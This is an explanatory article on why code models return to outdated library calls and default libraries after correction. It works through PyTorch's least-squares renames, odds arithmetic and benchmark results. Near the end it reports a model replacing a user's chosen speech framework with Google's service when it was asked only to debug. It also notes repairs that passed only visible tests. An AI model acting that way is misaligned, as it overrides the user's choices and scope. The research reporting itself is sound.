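# Why code models return to trained habits after being corrected

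## What training priors and corrections are, and how they conflict

Code models are language models that write, complete or edit programs. They learn from very large collections of existing code, and what they learn stays fixed once training ends, while software libraries keep changing. When a user corrects an outdated call or asks for something to be done another way, the model may comply for a while and then write the old form again.

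PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, has had three names for its least-squares function, which finds the X that brings AX as close as possible to B. In 2019 a code change, *Rename gels to lstsq*, renamed `torch.gels` to `torch.lstsq` and kept the old name as an alias with a warning attached. That made `torch.gels` a deprecated API, a function that the maintainers advise against using and may later remove. (An API is the set of functions a library offers, with their names, parameters and behaviour.) PyTorch removed the alias one version later, according to the release notes copied in *pypi torch 1.3.0*. In June 2021 the maintainers deprecated `torch.lstsq` too, in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`, and they removed it in version 1.13, released in October 2022.

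```python
X = torch.gels(B, A).solution[:A.size(1)]    # gone since PyTorch 1.3
X = torch.lstsq(B, A).solution[:A.size(1)]   # gone since PyTorch 1.13
X = torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B).solution        # current form
```

The last step changed more than the name. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *How and Why LLMs Use Deprecated APIs in Code Completion*, cite it as a move that left the parameters alone, but the warning in the documentation of PyTorch's *torch.lstsq* contradicts them: the new function takes its arguments in reverse order and returns different information. People trip over this as well. On PyTorch's forum Kiran, in *Torch.lstsq returns wrong results*, asked why the old function disagreed with the one in SciPy, another library, and got the short answer that he should use `torch.linalg.lstsq`. (His matrix consisted entirely of ones, and the old function assumed a matrix of full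 rank, which probably explains the wrong numbers.)

Suppose a user with a current version of PyTorch asks a code model for a least-squares fit and gets `torch.lstsq(B, A)`. This call is anachronistic, meaning that it works in another version of the library but not the one in use. The program crashes, and the user tells the model that `torch.lstsq` no longer exists and that `torch.linalg.lstsq` has replaced it. The model's next call is correct, but an hour later it uses `torch.lstsq` again in a different file.

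### Weights, context and the next token

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software selects one and adds it to the text the model uses to compute the next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are numbers that were adjusted in training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. The context is everything the model reads when it answers, including instructions, corrections, documentation, existing code and earlier turns. A correction adds text to the context without changing the weights, so it has an effect only while it stays in the context.

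In the PyTorch case, the old and new calls first differ right after `torch.`, where the next token begins either `linalg` or `lstsq`. They differ again a few tokens later, in the order of the arguments. A model that gets the name right but then follows habit writes `torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A)`, with the arguments reversed.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it has stored in its weights and can produce without help from the context. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) identifies it by querying the model with no added context and treating whatever comes back as parametric knowledge, correct or not. The training prior is the model's tendency, set by training, to produce one form of code over another before any correction. A default is what the model chooses when nobody has specified a choice, such as which library to use for web requests. A correction is a user's statement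 that something the model did is wrong and should be done differently. Compliance is the share of cases in which the final code or reply does what the correction asked.

If the weights hold `torch.lstsq` as a current function and the user says it has been removed, the context contradicts what the model learned in training. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (2024) classifies this as a context-memory conflict. An intra-memory conflict is between contradictory versions of the same thing that training has left in the weights. According to *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), it leads a model to answer similar inputs differently. Public code can cause this kind of conflict because it contains many old and new versions of the same calls. Wang and colleagues searched open-source Python projects for 21 pairs of old and new PyTorch calls and collected 4,726 functions containing an old call and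 6,406 containing a new one. A model trained on code like that has seen both forms thousands of times, mostly with nothing to mark which is current.

Some corrections override a model's default without contradicting any fact it has stored. For example, a user may ask for the `httpx` library instead of `requests`, though both work. Other corrections are wrong, so a model that accepted every statement in its context would be a poor tool. *Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) makes this point about prompt injection, in which someone plants false or hostile text in what the model reads.

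### The shift that a correction causes

How strong a correction has to be depends on how strong the habit is, and odds allow a comparison of the two. Take a model that writes the old call 99 times for every time it writes the new one, so that the odds for the new call are 1 to 99. Put the correction into the context, leave everything else as it was, and measure the odds again. Then:

> log-odds of the new form with the correction = log-odds of the new form without it + shift

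The equation holds for any system because the shift is defined as the difference between the two measurements. It does not imply that the model reasons by Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief based on evidence. It also covers only the two forms, so it does not apply to a reply that contains neither, such as a hand-written solver.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the first term on the right is the model's prior belief and the second is the weight of the evidence in the context. A formula built on that idea predicted the answers of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data. However, the main tests were yes-or-no questions about personality and attitudes, and none involved code. The arithmetic below depends only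 on the identity.

If the odds for the new call start at 1 to 99, a correction that multiplies them by 200 raises them to 200 to 99, or about two to one. In natural logarithms, that is −4.6 + 5.3 = 0.7.

| Factor by which the correction multiplies the odds | Probability that a call is new | Ten new calls in a row, if calls are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 1% | practically zero |
| 200 | 67% | about 2% |
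| 10,000 | 99% | about 91% |

With a factor of 200, a user who tried the correction on a single call would probably see it work, but over ten calls it would almost certainly fail at least once. Even with a factor of 10,000, roughly one ten-call session in eleven would include a relapse. Getting all ten calls right with 99% confidence requires a factor of nearly 100,000.

The same shift can make a correction appear to work or to fail, depending on how often the model wrote the new call before. If a correction multiplies the odds of the new call by about 7.4, a shift of 2 in natural log-odds, a model that wrote it 1% of the time now writes it 7% of the time, and one that wrote it 27% of the time now writes it 73% of the time. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, can sharpen the contrast. Under it, a correction that leaves the old form only slightly ahead has no visible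 effect.

The effect of a given correction also varies from one prompt to the next. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models false statements about world capitals in context, then asked for the capitals. Changing only the phrasing of the question moved the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points in a single model. A measured shift therefore applies only to the wording, model and surrounding text tested.

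### Why ten calls are not ten separate trials

The last column of the table multiplies a probability by itself ten times, which is valid only if the calls are independent. They aren't independent, because the first four calls are part of the context when the model writes its fifth.

Results from Wang and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the surrounding code matters. They cut real functions off just before a call and had seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, write the next line. The models used outdated calls in 70% to 90% of relevant completions when the original function did, and in 9% to 18% when it used the current call. For CodeLlama-7b, the odds of an outdated call were about 48 times higher when the original function used one, with no correction in the prompts. On a logarithmic scale, that is nearly three quarters of the effect of the imaginary correction, which changes the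 odds by a factor of 200. This comparison is loose because the two groups of functions come from different code and differ in more than age.

This dependence makes long runs of success likelier than the table suggests, and it makes failures cluster. If the first call has a 67% chance of being new, and each later call has a 97% chance (an invented figure) when all the calls before it were new, then all ten are new about 51% of the time. The other sessions contain an old call, often the first one, and the model writes every later call with that example in its context.

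A correction starts at a disadvantage because the rejected call is still in the context, the correction itself usually names it again, and the rest of the project may use it many times. The existing code then contradicts the correction, a situation known in the survey literature as an inter-context conflict. Bigelow and colleagues found that each further example in the context added less to the log-odds than the one before. If this carries over to code, fifty old calls would not have fifty times the effect of one.

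### Four causes that look alike from outside

When a model goes back to `torch.lstsq` after being corrected, the user sees only the repeated mistake, but it has at least four possible causes, which need different fixes.

The correction may no longer be in the context. Models read a limited amount of text, and coding agents (language models that read and edit files, run commands and work through many steps on a task) commonly shorten or summarise earlier turns when a session grows long. A new session also starts without the old one's corrections unless somebody has saved them. When the correction is missing, the shift in the identity is zero and the odds return to 99 to 1, so the relapse involves no conflict between habit and instruction. Checking whether this happened requires the exact text the model received when it relapsed, because the user's chat window may still show a correction that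 the model no longer receives.

The model may also misunderstand the correction. "Stop using gels" is ambiguous because `'gels'` is still a valid setting for the `driver` parameter of PyTorch's `torch.linalg.lstsq`. A user who writes only that `torch.gels` is gone may get `torch.lstsq`, which was the recommended replacement for almost two years, until June 2021. The model may also apply a correction to one file when the user meant the whole project. Writing out the new call and stating where the correction applies fixes these misunderstandings, but it helps much less when the model reverts for other reasons.

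The training prior may have outweighed the correction. In that case, the correction is in the context and the model can restate it accurately when asked, but it still writes the old call because the correction made that call less likely by too small a margin. Implausible corrections are probably more prone to this. Bae and colleagues told models that basic Python operators were deprecated, which would be extraordinary, and found the lowest compliance with those corrections.

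Finally, something else in the task may have favoured the old form. If the test machine still runs PyTorch 1.7, `torch.linalg.lstsq` does not exist on it, and an agent that has to make the tests pass has good reason to return to `torch.lstsq`. Similarly, an agent may be told not to mock the database (replace it with a stand-in for testing) when no database is reachable. It then cannot both follow the instruction and produce a passing test. Habit may also push it towards the mock, so an experimenter has to remove the competing goal and see whether the relapse goes away.

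To blame a relapse on the prior, an experimenter needs two controls. The first is to show that the correction is still in the context when the model writes the wrong call. The second is to show that the model follows the same request when no habit opposes it. For example, the experimenter could invent a library with two functions, `fit_a` and `fit_b`, tell the model to use `fit_b` in the same words and at the same distance from the task, and count how often it complies. If the model complies there but relapses on `torch.lstsq`, it can evidently read and follow such a correction, and the remaining difference is its training. The two versions must match closely. `torch.linalg.lstsq` requires swapped arguments as well as a new name, so a control that involves only renaming is easier for reasons unrelated to habit. Both versions also need the same tests, or none.

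Another baseline helps avoid crediting a correction with overcoming a habit the model never had. Fouilhé and colleagues asked their models the factual questions with no contradiction in the prompt. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, could not name the author of any book in the set, so when they accepted a false author from the context, they had no learned answer to override. For code, this means first running the request many times without the correction and recording how often the old call appears.

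Few experiments meet all of these conditions. Bae and colleagues meet the first because they stated in the prompt that a function was deprecated, and Llama 3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters still used it in most cases. They also recorded the model's uncorrected answer beforehand. But they did not include a matched request with no habit against it, and models this small may simply have failed to follow instructions.

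## Benchmarks of outdated and version-specific API calls

Several benchmarks (sets of test problems with known answers) measure how often models write outdated library calls, but hardly any include a correction. A few also measure how that rate changes when the prompt describes the function or names a library version.

### Deprecated functions in code completion

In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024), Wang and colleagues used documentation and change logs to identify 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements in eight Python libraries, namely NumPy, pandas, scikit-learn, SciPy, seaborn, TensorFlow, PyTorch and Transformers. In public code they found 9,022 functions that called a deprecated function and 19,103 that called a replacement. They cut each function off just before the call and gave the result to seven models as a prompt. The models ranged from CodeGen with 350 million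 parameters to GPT-3.5. The researchers added no library version or hint that anything had changed, but the code sometimes contained a clue. For example, one function checked for PyTorch 1.9.0 or later before the missing call.

Between 25% and 38% of the relevant completions used the deprecated function. A completion counted as relevant only if it contained the deprecated function or its replacement, and 77% to 91% of completions contained neither, because a line of code can usually continue in many ways. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate, 37.4%, but only 13.2% of its completions were relevant, so about 5% of all its completions used the deprecated function. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), which proposes making models unlearn old calls, overstates the rate by citing 37.4% as the deprecated share of GPT-3.5's API calls in general.

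The overall rate also depends on the mix of test cases, which contained twice as many up-to-date functions as outdated ones. CodeLlama-7b used the old call in 87% of relevant completions when the original code used it and in 12% when the original code used the replacement, for an overall rate of 34%. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the overall rate would have been 47%.

These percentages come from greedy decoding, which shows which form was more probable but not by how much. For the six models with public weights, Wang and colleagues also added up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each of the two names. The deprecated name was more probable after outdated code and the replacement after up-to-date code, with p-values near zero. With thousands of prompts, even a small average difference can produce such a p-value, so the test does not show how large a shift a correction would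 need.

They blame the models' training data, which mixes old and new calls, and the lack of any information about deprecation when the model answers. They inferred the first cause from public code, because the training data for GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama isn't public. The rate of outdated calls also varied widely between libraries, from around 20% or lower for NumPy, scikit-learn and TensorFlow to between 50% and 70% for PyTorch. They suggest that models have fewer clues about which call to use when old and new calls appear in similar code, as happens when a function merely moves to another module. To test this, they measured how many variable and function names the two kinds of code shared. The overlap was highest for Transformers, whose rates ran from 40% to 100%, but seaborn and NumPy had almost the same overlap and quite different rates (20% to 60% against less than 20%). The explanation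 is plausible, but the evidence is limited to eight libraries, one of them represented by only 163 functions.

### Two repairs for a deprecated call

Wang and colleagues then tried to repair the bad completions using their table of known replacements. Their ReplaceAPI method swaps the deprecated name and everything after it for the new name, then lets the model finish the line. InsertPrompt in effect tests whether the model follows a correction. It adds a code comment with the rejected line and an instruction to use the replacement, then has the model write the line again.

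| Model | ReplaceAPI: uses new function | ReplaceAPI: matches original line | InsertPrompt: uses new function | InsertPrompt: matches original line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350m | 92.1% | 30.8% | 25.7% | 8.9% |
| CodeGen-6b | 85.2% | 43.5% | 77.4% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-1.3b | 99.6% | 31.7% | 93.5% | 24.4% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99.5% | 48.1% | 95.5% | 43.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | not possible | not possible | 97.2% | 20.5% |

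ReplaceAPI needs control over the model's choice of tokens, which OpenAI does not give to users of GPT-3.5. Where it can be used, it guarantees little beyond the function's name. In one case it replaced `tf.saved_model.loader.load` with `tf.saved_model.load`, and CodeGen-2b continued with `_meta_graph_def(...)`, producing the name of a function that does not exist. Wrong arguments were a more common problem. If a model writes `torch.lstsq(B, A)` and ReplaceAPI swaps in `torch.linalg.lstsq`, the model may still put the arguments in the old order, and the repair would count as a successful use of the new function.

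The InsertPrompt figures appear to show that corrections work, at least for the better models. CodeGen-350m ignored the comment three times out of four, even though it had the lowest rate of deprecated calls of all seven models. The cause was probably an inability to follow the instruction rather than a strong habit. DeepSeek-1.3b, a small model in a version trained to follow instructions, complied 93.5% of the time.

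Compliance was easier in this test than it would be in a real project, for two reasons. Wang and colleagues used only prompts from up-to-date functions, because those come with a correct line to compare against, so the surrounding code already made the new call more likely. The comment was also directly above the line the model had to write. Even so, at a compliance rate of 95.5% per call, a model would get ten calls in a row right only 63% of the time if the calls were independent.

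### LibEvoBench: questions tied to a release

Wang and colleagues did not account for which library version each function was written for when they scored completions, which makes the deprecated-use rates hard to interpret. A project that runs on an old release needs the old call, and many of the 9,022 outdated functions probably came from such projects. A model that matched its completion to the older code gave a sensible answer, but that answer still raised the deprecated-use rate.

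Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tie every question in *LibEvoBench* to a specific library release. They searched GitHub for projects whose dependency file pins PyTorch, NumPy or SciPy to an exact version, then identified the function in that version that each call refers to. For 29 releases of the three libraries, they also recorded the public functions and their parameters, including a function only if it appeared in both the documentation and the installed package. They call a function stable if it kept the same parameters in every release they covered, and evolving if some release added it, removed it or changed its parameters. Evolving functions make up between 33% and 71% of the total, depending on the library.

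The benchmark has about 124,000 questions in three tasks. In API Calling, the model fills in a missing call in real code, with four levels of help. In API Identification, the model names a function from a library version, a module and a description, without seeing any code. For example, given SciPy 1.7, `scipy.fft` and a description of the inverse fast Hankel transform, it should answer `ifht`. In Signature Recall, the model gets a function's full name and a version and writes out the parameters from memory.

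| Level | What the prompt adds to the unfinished code | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | nothing | the function |
| L1 | a description of the function with its name blanked out | the function |
| L2 | the same description and a comment such as `# requires: scipy==1.7` | the function |
| L3 | the version comment and the function's name, without the description | the arguments |

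Cipollone and colleagues ran thirteen models on it, the newest being GPT-5.5 from April 2026. Moving from L0 to L1 raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points across the models. They attribute this gain to documentation, but the descriptions contained no signature or function name, and a filter had removed any mention of versions. The remaining text described what the programmer wanted to do at that point, which is often unclear from unfinished code. The gain shows that models choose better when the prompt states the purpose of a call. The L1 prompts do not test whether models would drop an outdated call when given the current documentation.

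Adding the version at L2 barely changed accuracy. On PyTorch's evolving functions, accuracy rose by 1.2 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Gemini 3 Flash, and fell by 0.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cipollone and colleagues therefore call the models "version-oblivious", which may be too strong. A version number can only help a model name a function if the right name depends on the version, and hardly any of the wrong answers at L2 were names from another release. The surrounding code was also written for the release in question, so it may already have indicated the version. Models confuse versions most often in parameters, but L3 and Signature Recall include the version in every prompt, so there is no run without it for comparison.

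A version tag also gives a model much less information than a correction does. A comment that the project requires a certain release leaves the model to work out what changed in that release, while a user who writes that `torch.lstsq` was removed and replaced by `torch.linalg.lstsq` states the change. With InsertPrompt, CodeLlama-7b, a far weaker model than GPT-5.5, switched to the new function in 95.5% of cases. A model's failure to follow version tags is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to a correction.

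### Why scores fall on functions that changed

All thirteen models that Cipollone and colleagues tested did worse on evolving functions than on stable ones. They give the gap for the strongest models as 7 to 10 points in one passage and 5 to 10 in another. Their leaderboard shows gaps of 5.6 points for GPT-5.4, 6.2 for GPT-5.5, 6.9 for Sonnet 4.6, and around 12 for GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. They found the same pattern in three other libraries (Django, Transformers and aiohttp), using the two tasks that need no project code.

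The gap between scores on stable and evolving functions roughly halved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but the newer model also made fewer mistakes on stable functions. GPT-5.1 fell short of a perfect score by 16.2 points on stable functions and 28.4 on evolving ones, and GPT-5.4 by 8.0 and 13.6. In both models the shortfall is about 1.7 times as large on evolving functions as on stable ones, which suggests that GPT-5.4 improved in general and not at handling API changes in particular.

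The deficit is small at the oldest releases and grows towards the newest. On PyTorch, GPT-5.1 trails by 7.5 points at the oldest release and by 24.8 at the newest. Knowledge cutoffs explain only part of the decline in scores on evolving functions. Cipollone and colleagues compared release dates with each model's published cutoff. For models whose cutoff falls in the middle of the range, scores on evolving functions dropped by 4.8 points over the releases before the cutoff and by a further 8.3 after it. Scores also decline for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, which have a cutoff of August 2025, and for GPT-5.5, which has a cutoff of December 2025, although every release in the benchmark predates these cutoffs.

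Cipollone and colleagues attribute the rest to how much code using each release existed at the time of training, which fits the pattern, though they did not measure it. They also argue that stable functions are a fair control because these come from the same releases and differ only in not having changed. But stable functions have, by definition, kept the same parameters since the earliest release in the benchmark, whereas an evolving function may have appeared last year. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from ignorance of new functions rather than a preference for old ones. A model that has never seen a function needs its documentation, but one that prefers an older function might write the old call even with the documentation in its context.

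### Anachronistic answers as a class of error

The breakdown of wrong answers helps to separate the two. Cipollone and colleagues look up each answer in their record of releases and class it as correct, invalid (a real function in that release, but the wrong one), anachronistic (from another release) or unknown (in no release). Parameters have no invalid class. The shares for PyTorch's evolving functions are as follows.

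| Task | Model | Correct | Invalid | Anachronistic | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a function from its description | GPT-5.1 | 54.8% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 34.2% |
| Naming a function from its description | GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 8.0% | 0.5% | 6.7% |
| Listing a function's parameters | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | n/a | 12.2% | 26.3% |
| Listing a function's parameters | GPT-5.5 | 87.1% | n/a | 6.3% | 6.5% |

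Anachronistic function names are almost absent, which seems to contradict the deprecated-use rates of 25% to 38% from 2024. Definitions explain some of the difference. The naming task gives the model the module, so `torch.lstsq` is not a possible answer to a question about `torch.linalg`. A deprecated function that is still in the documentation also counts as existing. PyTorch 1.9 deprecated `torch.lstsq` but kept it, so a model that wrote it for that release instead of `torch.linalg.lstsq` would have been marked invalid rather than anachronistic.

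GPT-5.5 made far fewer parameter mistakes than GPT-5.1, but about half of its wrong parameters belonged to another release, compared with a third for GPT-5.1. Some of the other wrong parameters may not be errors, because certain functions accept parameters that their signatures do not list. When the models wrote calls at L3, the share from another release fell to 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.8% for GPT-5.1. Cipollone and colleagues suggest that models use only the parameters they are most sure of when writing code, but have to list every parameter when asked for the full signature.

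An anachronistic answer can be too new as well as too old. For example, a model asked about NumPy 1.19 might list a parameter from a later release, which is the opposite of the error users complain about when a model keeps returning to old code. The published rates for anachronistic answers count both errors together.

Cipollone and colleagues combine accuracy and anachronism in one number, the Software Evolution Understanding Score (SEUS). For each release they take the model's score on stable functions, S, and on evolving functions, E, and compute the harmonic mean, B = 2SE / (S + E), which lies closer to the lower of the two. For one library and one task the score is then:

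> average of B over releases − 0.5 × standard deviation of E over releases − 0.5 × anachronism rate

The final score averages this over all libraries and tasks. Suppose a model gets 0.80 on stable functions and 0.60 on evolving ones. The harmonic mean is 0.96 / 1.40 = 0.686, a little below the ordinary average of 0.70. If its evolving score varies between releases with a standard deviation of 0.05 and 10% of its answers are anachronistic, subtracting the penalties of 0.025 and 0.05 gives about 0.611.

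GPT-5.4 leads with 86.0 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.5 with 85.1 and Sonnet 4.6 with 81.0, while the smallest Qwen3.5 model gets 52.6. GPT-5.5 comes second because its scores vary more between releases. The anachronism penalty never exceeds 1.8 points for any model, so the ranking depends almost entirely on accuracy. Varying the weight of each penalty between 0 and 1 barely changed the order. SEUS is useful for comparing what models know about a library's history, but it is little help in predicting how hard it will be to get a model to stop using an old call.

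### Thinking time and tools

In the main runs, the models could not think before answering or use tools. A coding agent can do both, so it could look up the right call. Cipollone and colleagues argue that agents also write most calls without deliberation, and so draw on the same knowledge. If so, an agent checks the documentation only when it notices a gap in its knowledge, which is unlikely for a call it has seen thousands of times in training.

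In a partial test on PyTorch, thinking time raised the scores of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sonnet 4.6. The deficit at the newest release shrank slightly, from 24.8 to 21.7 points for GPT-5.1 and from 11.5 to 10.9 for Sonnet 4.6, but it still widened from old releases to new ones. The version comment helped a little more than before, by 1.7 to 2.8 points. When Sonnet 4.6 was also given a web-search tool along with thinking time, it never searched in 16,444 questions, all of which stated the version.

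The search result is weaker evidence about agents than it looks. The instructions told the model to output only the missing text, which did little to encourage searching. The model also got no feedback when it was wrong. In a real project, the program would crash, and the error message would often identify the problem.

### Benchmarks that run the code

*GitChameleon* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025; listed in LibEvoBench's references as GitChameleon 2.0) tests models by running their code. It has 328 hand-written Python problems, each about a documented breaking change in one of 26 libraries. The prompt names the required version, and hidden tests run the model's answer with that version installed. In one problem, GPT-4o mini had to draw a violin plot with the plotting library seaborn and used the argument `bw`, although the required version takes `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. The releases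 date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training.

The largest commercial models solved 48% to 51% of the problems, led by OpenAI's o1 at 51.2%. All of these models are from mid-2025 or earlier. GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-5.1 on LibEvoBench, so newer models would probably do better on this benchmark too.

A failed test may have nothing to do with versions. Unlike LibEvoBench, the benchmark has no matched problems about functions that never changed, so some unknown part of the 49% to 52% failure rate is ordinary bad code. Models did worst on features newly added in a release, solving 25% to 50% of those problems at the first attempt, and best on functions that had kept their name but changed their behaviour (55% to 65%). This pattern again looks more like missing knowledge than a preference for old forms.

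Other benchmarks differ mainly in how they score answers. VersiCode compares the text of the answer with a reference, as Wang and colleagues did, and so may reject a working alternative. LibEvolutionEval covers eight libraries, and *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) reports that retrieving documentation for the right version can help on this benchmark. The paper's own benchmark, VersionExec, runs programs under an old and a new version of each library. Its problems are built from functions in the newer version that differ in the older one, so a model can fail by writing code that is too new. RustEvo tests Rust, while LibEvoBench and GitChameleon test only Python. CodeUpdateArena tests whether models can adopt invented updates to library functions, which is closer to correcting a model.

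Misra and colleagues also gave the models the library documentation that a search had ranked most relevant. This raised GPT-4.1's score from 48.5% to 58.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 48.8% to 56.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score with documentation, at 59.4%. But the search found only about half of the relevant pages, so many of the remaining failures could be due to the search rather than the models.

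Tools did not reliably help either. GPT-4o solved 49.1% of the problems unaided, but only 24% to 34% as an agent with web search, depending on the search engine. Adding a sandbox where it could run its code raised this to between 33% and 50%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had internet access and a terminal, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it solved 48.8%, the same as the model alone. These agents are from 2025, and current ones may well search and test more readily, but the results show that access to documentation doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it well.

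An error message helped much more. Misra and colleagues showed models that had failed the output of a visible test, along with their own explanation of their code, and had them try again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 48.8% to 65.9%, repairing a third of its failures, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 44.2% to 70.4%. An error message resembles a correction because it arrives after the mistake and often names the argument that caused it. Some repairs passed only the visible test, and the gap between visible and hidden test scores widened for every model. Each problem also ends once the function is repaired, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the model would go back to `bw` in the next plot.

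## Experiments on default libraries, languages and coding style

When a model passes an outdated argument to seaborn, the program fails and the error message points to the mistake. Picking Flask for a web server when the user would have picked FastAPI, a newer alternative, causes no error because both work. Studies of these defaults count what models choose when the prompt leaves the choice open, so they measure the training prior without any correction. A few also add an instruction and count again.

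### Libraries

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems with reference solutions. They left out every task whose description named a library from its reference solution. The models, released between 2022 and 2024, included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several smaller open models. The researchers asked each model for three answers per task and counted the imports. Every model imported the same three libraries most often: NumPy for numerical arrays, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts.

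Models used NumPy in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution does not use it. This count seems to pool all eight models, since individual models did this in 76 to 165 tasks. Using NumPy in these tasks is not an error, because a reference solution is only one way of doing the task. The prompt also told the models to "choose, import and use at least one external library", so a model that would have computed an average in plain Python had to import a library.

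To test whether that instruction caused the pattern, Twist and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-4o mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder with three other wordings. One made external libraries optional, one did not mention them, and one asked for the standard library "unless strictly necessary". Only the last clearly reduced imports, and even then the libraries the models did import came from the same familiar set.

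Each model used 32 to 39 distinct libraries, about as many as the 34 in the benchmark's reference solutions. Twist and colleagues contrast these counts with the more than 7,000 Python libraries that people downloaded over 100,000 times in July 2025, but the reference solutions are a fairer comparison because they solve the same tasks.

Open-ended prompts gave stronger evidence of narrow defaults. Twist and colleagues asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for each of five projects, including a database layer, a web scraper and a web server. All eight models used SQLAlchemy for the database in at least 99 of 100 answers, and Requests and BeautifulSoup for the scraper every time. The researchers also looked for alternatives that were gaining GitHub stars faster than the default.

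| Kind of task | Default and its share | Alternative and its share |
|---|---|---|
| Computation (benchmark) | pandas, 58% | Polars, 0% |
| Charts (benchmark) | Matplotlib, 57% | Plotly, a single task |
| Web server (project) | Flask, 88% | FastAPI, 9% |
| Distributed computing (project) | Dask, 52% | Ray, 16%; Celery, 0.4% |

The star counts run to December 2024, but GPT-3.5's training data ends in September 2021, when Polars was about a year old, so some of the neglect probably reflects gaps in training data. The averages also hide differences between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI more often than Flask (48% against 39%), while five of the eight models never used FastAPI.

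Counts of how often a model uses a library are a poor guide to how far a correction would have to shift the odds. If a model uses SQLAlchemy in 100 out of 100 answers, the odds in favour of SQLAlchemy are probably at least 30 to 1, but they could equally be 10,000 to 1. Telling these apart would take the model's token probabilities or far more samples.

### Programming languages

Twist and colleagues then gave the models six sets of small programming tasks, after removing every task that named a language. Overall, the models answered in Python for 90% to 97% of tasks. Python's share was only 39% to 78% on AixBench, whose tasks come from comments on Java methods, and both Claude models wrote Java more often than Python there. Since no task named a language, the phrasing alone must have moved the models towards Java.

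They also wrote five project prompts for which they considered Python a poor choice, including a low-latency trading platform and a web server for many simultaneous requests. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. The paper's abstract reports this as 58%, which is a share of combinations, not of answers. JavaScript led in 8 combinations, and no model ever used Rust. How poorly Python suits these projects is partly a matter of opinion, since a first sketch of a program does not have to be fast. Python is most clearly a poor choice for the trading platform, but seven of the eight models mostly used it there.

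### Recommending one thing and writing another

Twist and colleagues asked the same eight models to rank the best languages for a trading platform. Seven put C++ first and one put Rust first, but none then used its first choice most often.

To measure this gap across all projects, the researchers asked each model for its ranking three times, averaged the ranks, and compared the result with a ranking of what the model had written. They used Kendall's tau, a statistic that checks two rankings pair by pair. A pair is concordant if both rankings put its two items in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. The version that allows for ties is

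> τ = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the pairs tied only in the first or only in the second ranking. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

In the researchers' example, GPT-4o mini ranked twelve languages for the web server, with Go first, JavaScript third and Python eighth. When it wrote the code, it used JavaScript in 73% of answers, Python in 28% and Go in 2%. The nine languages it never used tie for last place. Comparing the two rankings gives 22 concordant pairs, 8 discordant pairs and 36 ties, so Kendall's τ = 14 / √(30 × 66), or about 0.31. With only twelve items, a value that size arises easily by chance.

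The correlation between what a model recommended and what it used was not statistically significant in any of the 40 combinations of model and language project. For library projects, it was significant in 9 of 40. These results exaggerate the inconsistency, because the test has little power when a model uses only one or two items and the rest are tied. For the database project, all eight models recommended SQLAlchemy first and almost always used it, yet none of those eight correlations was significant. More convincing evidence of inconsistency is that a model's top recommended language was also its most used one in only 7 of 40 cases.

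*The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai et al., 2025) found a similar gap in how models choose between service providers such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Seven models ranked the providers for a task, and the study compared each ranking with the services the models used in their code. The two agreed to a statistically significant degree in only 8.1% of cases.

A model can name a better choice and still write its default because a request to rank languages and a request for code lead to different text. The first is likely to produce a comparison like those in articles and forum threads, while a request for initial code is likely to produce what people usually wrote in answer to similar requests. The model doesn't have to compare the options before it writes the code. If the ranking is not in the context, what the model knows about the better choice affects the code only as far as that knowledge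 happens to influence the first few tokens.

If that explanation is right, a model should follow its own ranking of languages more often once it has written the ranking down. Twist and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder by adding an instruction to think step by step about the language, to double-check the choice, or to list the best languages first and use the list. The models used the top-ranked language in 3 of 10 cases with the original prompts and in 23 of 30 with the added instructions. Qwen-2.5-Coder went from writing the web server in Python every time to writing it in Go in more than 90% of answers.

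The default language may be a reasonable choice. "Best" in a ranking may mean fastest, while someone who asks for initial code without naming a language may want something easy to read and run. The added instructions told the models to pay more attention to the choice of language, so they changed the task as well as the context.

### Replacing a service that the user already chose

An open prompt contains no user preference for the model to override. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing this by giving models code that already used a particular service. One of the researchers had asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a speech-recognition program built on Dragonfly, an open-source framework. The model rewrote the program to use Google's speech recognition, while GPT-3.5 added the missing lines and left the rest unchanged.

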